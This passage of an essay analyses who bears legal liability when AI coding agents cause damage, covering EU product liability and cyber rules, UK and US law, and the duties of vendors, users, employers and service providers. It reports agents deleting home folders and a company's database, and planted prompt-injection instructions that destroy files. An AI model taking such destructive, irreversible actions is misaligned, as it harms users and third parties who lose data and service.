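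It is also unclear whether a secure default must include a sandbox. The phrase doesn't specify a protection, so a vendor could argue that permission prompts or an automated reviewer are enough. The European Commission published guidance in July 2026, but it isn't binding.

The act may do little about accidents. It deals with cybersecurity, and it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection fits that definition well. But if an agent deletes the home folder because it mishandled a tilde, no attacker is involved, so a regulator might not consider the deletion a cybersecurity failure.

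### EU rules on compensation

A separate law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), lets people claim compensation from manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product whether people install it or use it online.

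A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several details of this test could matter for coding agents:

- Warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a vendor can't avoid liability just by listing everything that might go wrong.
- Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. A developer who approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it seems comparable.
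- A manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.
- A better product on the market doesn't by itself prove a defect. A claimant couldn't win just by showing that Codex has its sandbox on by default and another agent doesn't.

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A vendor would probably use this argument against someone who had turned on bypass mode. But it couldn't rely on terms of service that made the user responsible for everything, because a contract can't limit this liability towards the injured person.

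The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a case against a company that knows far more about the product than they do. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product is defective if the company fails to do so. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the claimant may only have to show that a defect is likely. A breach of a mandatory safety requirement can also create a presumption of defect. Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, an insecure default might therefore help a claimant win compensation as well as expose the vendor to a fine.

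#### Which losses count

The directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. The table shows how it applies to losses a coding agent could cause, assuming the agent was defective and the defect caused the loss.

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The only copy of someone's family photographs | Yes | The directive covers the destruction of private data |
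| Photographs with a free backup | Probably not | The victim has no material loss after restoring them |
| Code written for a job | No | It excludes data used for professional purposes |
| A file used for both work and private life | No | Partly professional use is enough to exclude data |
| A stolen SSH key or leaked messages | Not for the leak itself | It treats leaks separately from destroyed data |
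| An unexpected cloud bill | Not by itself | It excludes purely financial loss |
| A company's deleted database | No | Only natural persons can claim, and the data are professional |

Many people use coding agents for work, so the directive would leave out much of what they could lose. A freelancer who loses a client's project is a natural person, but the project is still professional data. Businesses have to rely on their contracts and on other national law, so a vendor's terms of service may matter a great deal to them.

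The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects. Someone who buys an application containing a volunteer's free harness may therefore have a claim that they might not have if they had downloaded the harness itself.

#### From directive to national law

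EU countries must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. As of June, only Hungary had passed its legislation, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland's government has said it will meet the deadline, but it hadn't published a draft law when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December.

Older products stay under the previous rules, but a product that is substantially modified by an update counts as new from the date of the update. Coding agents change often, so courts may have to decide whether a new permission system or a more capable model counts as a substantial modification.

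The European Commission proposed another law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, notes that other claims therefore depend on national rules, under which it can be complicated to prove that an AI malfunctioned and who is responsible.

### The position in the UK and the US

UK law currently gives consumers less protection from faulty software. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harm from AI under the private law of England and Wales. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the taskforce concluded that product liability without fault typically applies only when the AI is part of a tangible product. An AI system can't itself be liable, but an employer may be liable for an employee who uses one negligently.

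The taskforce also concluded that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. This might not help the vendor of a coding agent much, because accidental deletion is now a well-documented risk. The taskforce's statement isn't law, although English judges have adopted its earlier statements on other subjects.

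The UK rules may change. In October 2026, the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposed treating software and AI systems as products and compensating people for destroyed data. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its recommendations in late 2027. Parliament would then have to act on them.

American and British security agencies helped write the 2026 guidance against giving agents broad access. It is official advice on good practice and doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Product liability in the United States is mostly a matter of state law.

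4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts. The EU's new rules are too recent to have been tested. Judges will have to decide how much safety the public can expect from a program whose purpose is to run commands, whether a user is at fault for approving an unreadable command, and whether a hobby project becomes professional once it earns a little money.

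### Who should bear the burden?

The law leaves many losses with whoever suffers them, so the practical question of who should prevent or pay for them remains. A sensible starting point is that each party should be responsible for the risks it can see and reduce most cheaply.

#### The vendor

A vendor can spread the cost of protection over all its users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good sandbox costs $10 million to build and maintain and a million people use it, so the cost is $10 each. If each of them instead spent three hours setting up a container, at $60 an hour, the total would be $180 million, and some of the containers would be misconfigured. The vendor's advantage grows with the number of users.

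Vendors also learn about failures that a single user would rarely see. If an agent does serious damage in one session in 10,000, someone who runs 500 sessions a year has about a 95% chance of seeing none. A vendor whose users run 100,000 sessions a day would have about ten cases a day, though it would know only about those that users reported or it detected. The vendor may therefore have enough data to publish a failure rate, which a single user has little basis for estimating.

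However, a vendor doesn't know which file on a laptop is irreplaceable. If it had to pay for every loss, it might block useful actions or raise prices for everyone. With higher prices, careful users would help pay for those who keep live database passwords beside their test code. There may also be more than one vendor, because one company's harness often runs another company's model. Under the EU directive, if both products were defective and caused the same damage, the injured person could seek full compensation from either.

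#### The user

Users know their own data and credentials best, and making them bear some of the loss gives them a reason to make backups and keep passwords away from the agent. The case for holding users responsible is strongest when they understood the risk and turned off a working sandbox.

The case for holding the user responsible is weaker when the user had formal control but not enough information to use it well. For example, a token may allow more than its owner knows, or a command's effects may not be clear from its text. Amazon's rule that users are responsible for all of Kiro's actions does not make this distinction.

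#### The employer

Employers choose the agent, decide what access their staff have and how much time there is for review, and benefit from the work. Amazon was aiming for 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to unnamed sources cited in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* (2026). Such a target doesn't force anyone to be careless, but an employee under pressure to use agents and deliver faster has less freedom than someone experimenting at home.

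James Andersen, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, says developers under this strain give AI "a bit too much latitude". TechTarget also cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. Of those surveyed, 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. If about half of developers sometimes skip this check, dismissing or blaming individuals is unlikely to fix the problem.

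Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that CNBC found someone had removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon told Fortune that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved AI, Amazon said, its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. That explanation is fairer than "user error" alone because it includes the employer's responsibility to limit the damage a mistake can do.

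#### The service provider

As in the PocketOS case, the company that runs a database or cloud service can limit the damage by issuing narrower tokens and delaying deletions. Amazon advises Kiro users to supply credentials with minimal permissions if they turn off confirmation prompts. Users can do this only if the service offers such credentials.

The provider often can't tell whether a request came from an agent or whether the customer wanted it. If it questioned every deletion, ordinary automation would stop working. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a provider to make serious mistakes reversible where it can, but less reasonable to expect it to guess the customer's intentions. Delaying deletion so that it can be reversed also causes problems when a customer needs data gone immediately, for example to comply with a privacy request.

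### People who chose none of the settings

Even if users accept the risk when they choose bypass mode, the other people an agent harms do not, and they never see the warning in its settings. PocketOS's car-rental customers lost access to recent bookings, although they had no say in which agent the company used. In one of Amazon's March outages, millions of shoppers couldn't check out or use their accounts for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Whatever part AI played in that outage, those shoppers couldn't have checked how Amazon reviewed its changes.

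The EU directive allows any natural person to claim, including someone who never bought or used the product. Suppose two people share a laptop, and one runs a defective coding agent that deletes the other's private photographs. The owner of the photographs can claim against the vendor. Even if the agent's user was also careless, the vendor's liability to the owner isn't reduced, because the user counts as a third party. A court could take the carelessness into account if the owner is legally responsible for the user, as might be the case with a young child.

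The same protection applies when an attacker helps cause the damage. If an attacker plants an instruction that exploits a defect and destroys private files, the vendor can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker.

But the directive does little for people harmed by an outage or a leak. A shopper who can't place an order has usually suffered only inconvenience or financial loss. Someone whose records an agent exposes may have a claim under data protection law. Businesses that depend on the damaged service will mostly have to rely on their contract with its operator, and the operator may be unable to recover what it pays them from the agent's vendor.

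People outside a project depend on precautions that others take. A developer can reasonably risk losing their own side project to work faster, but can't accept the risk of a medical records leak on the patients' behalf. An employer that holds such records has a stronger reason to lock the sandbox on and keep live credentials away from agents than it would if only its own code were at stake.
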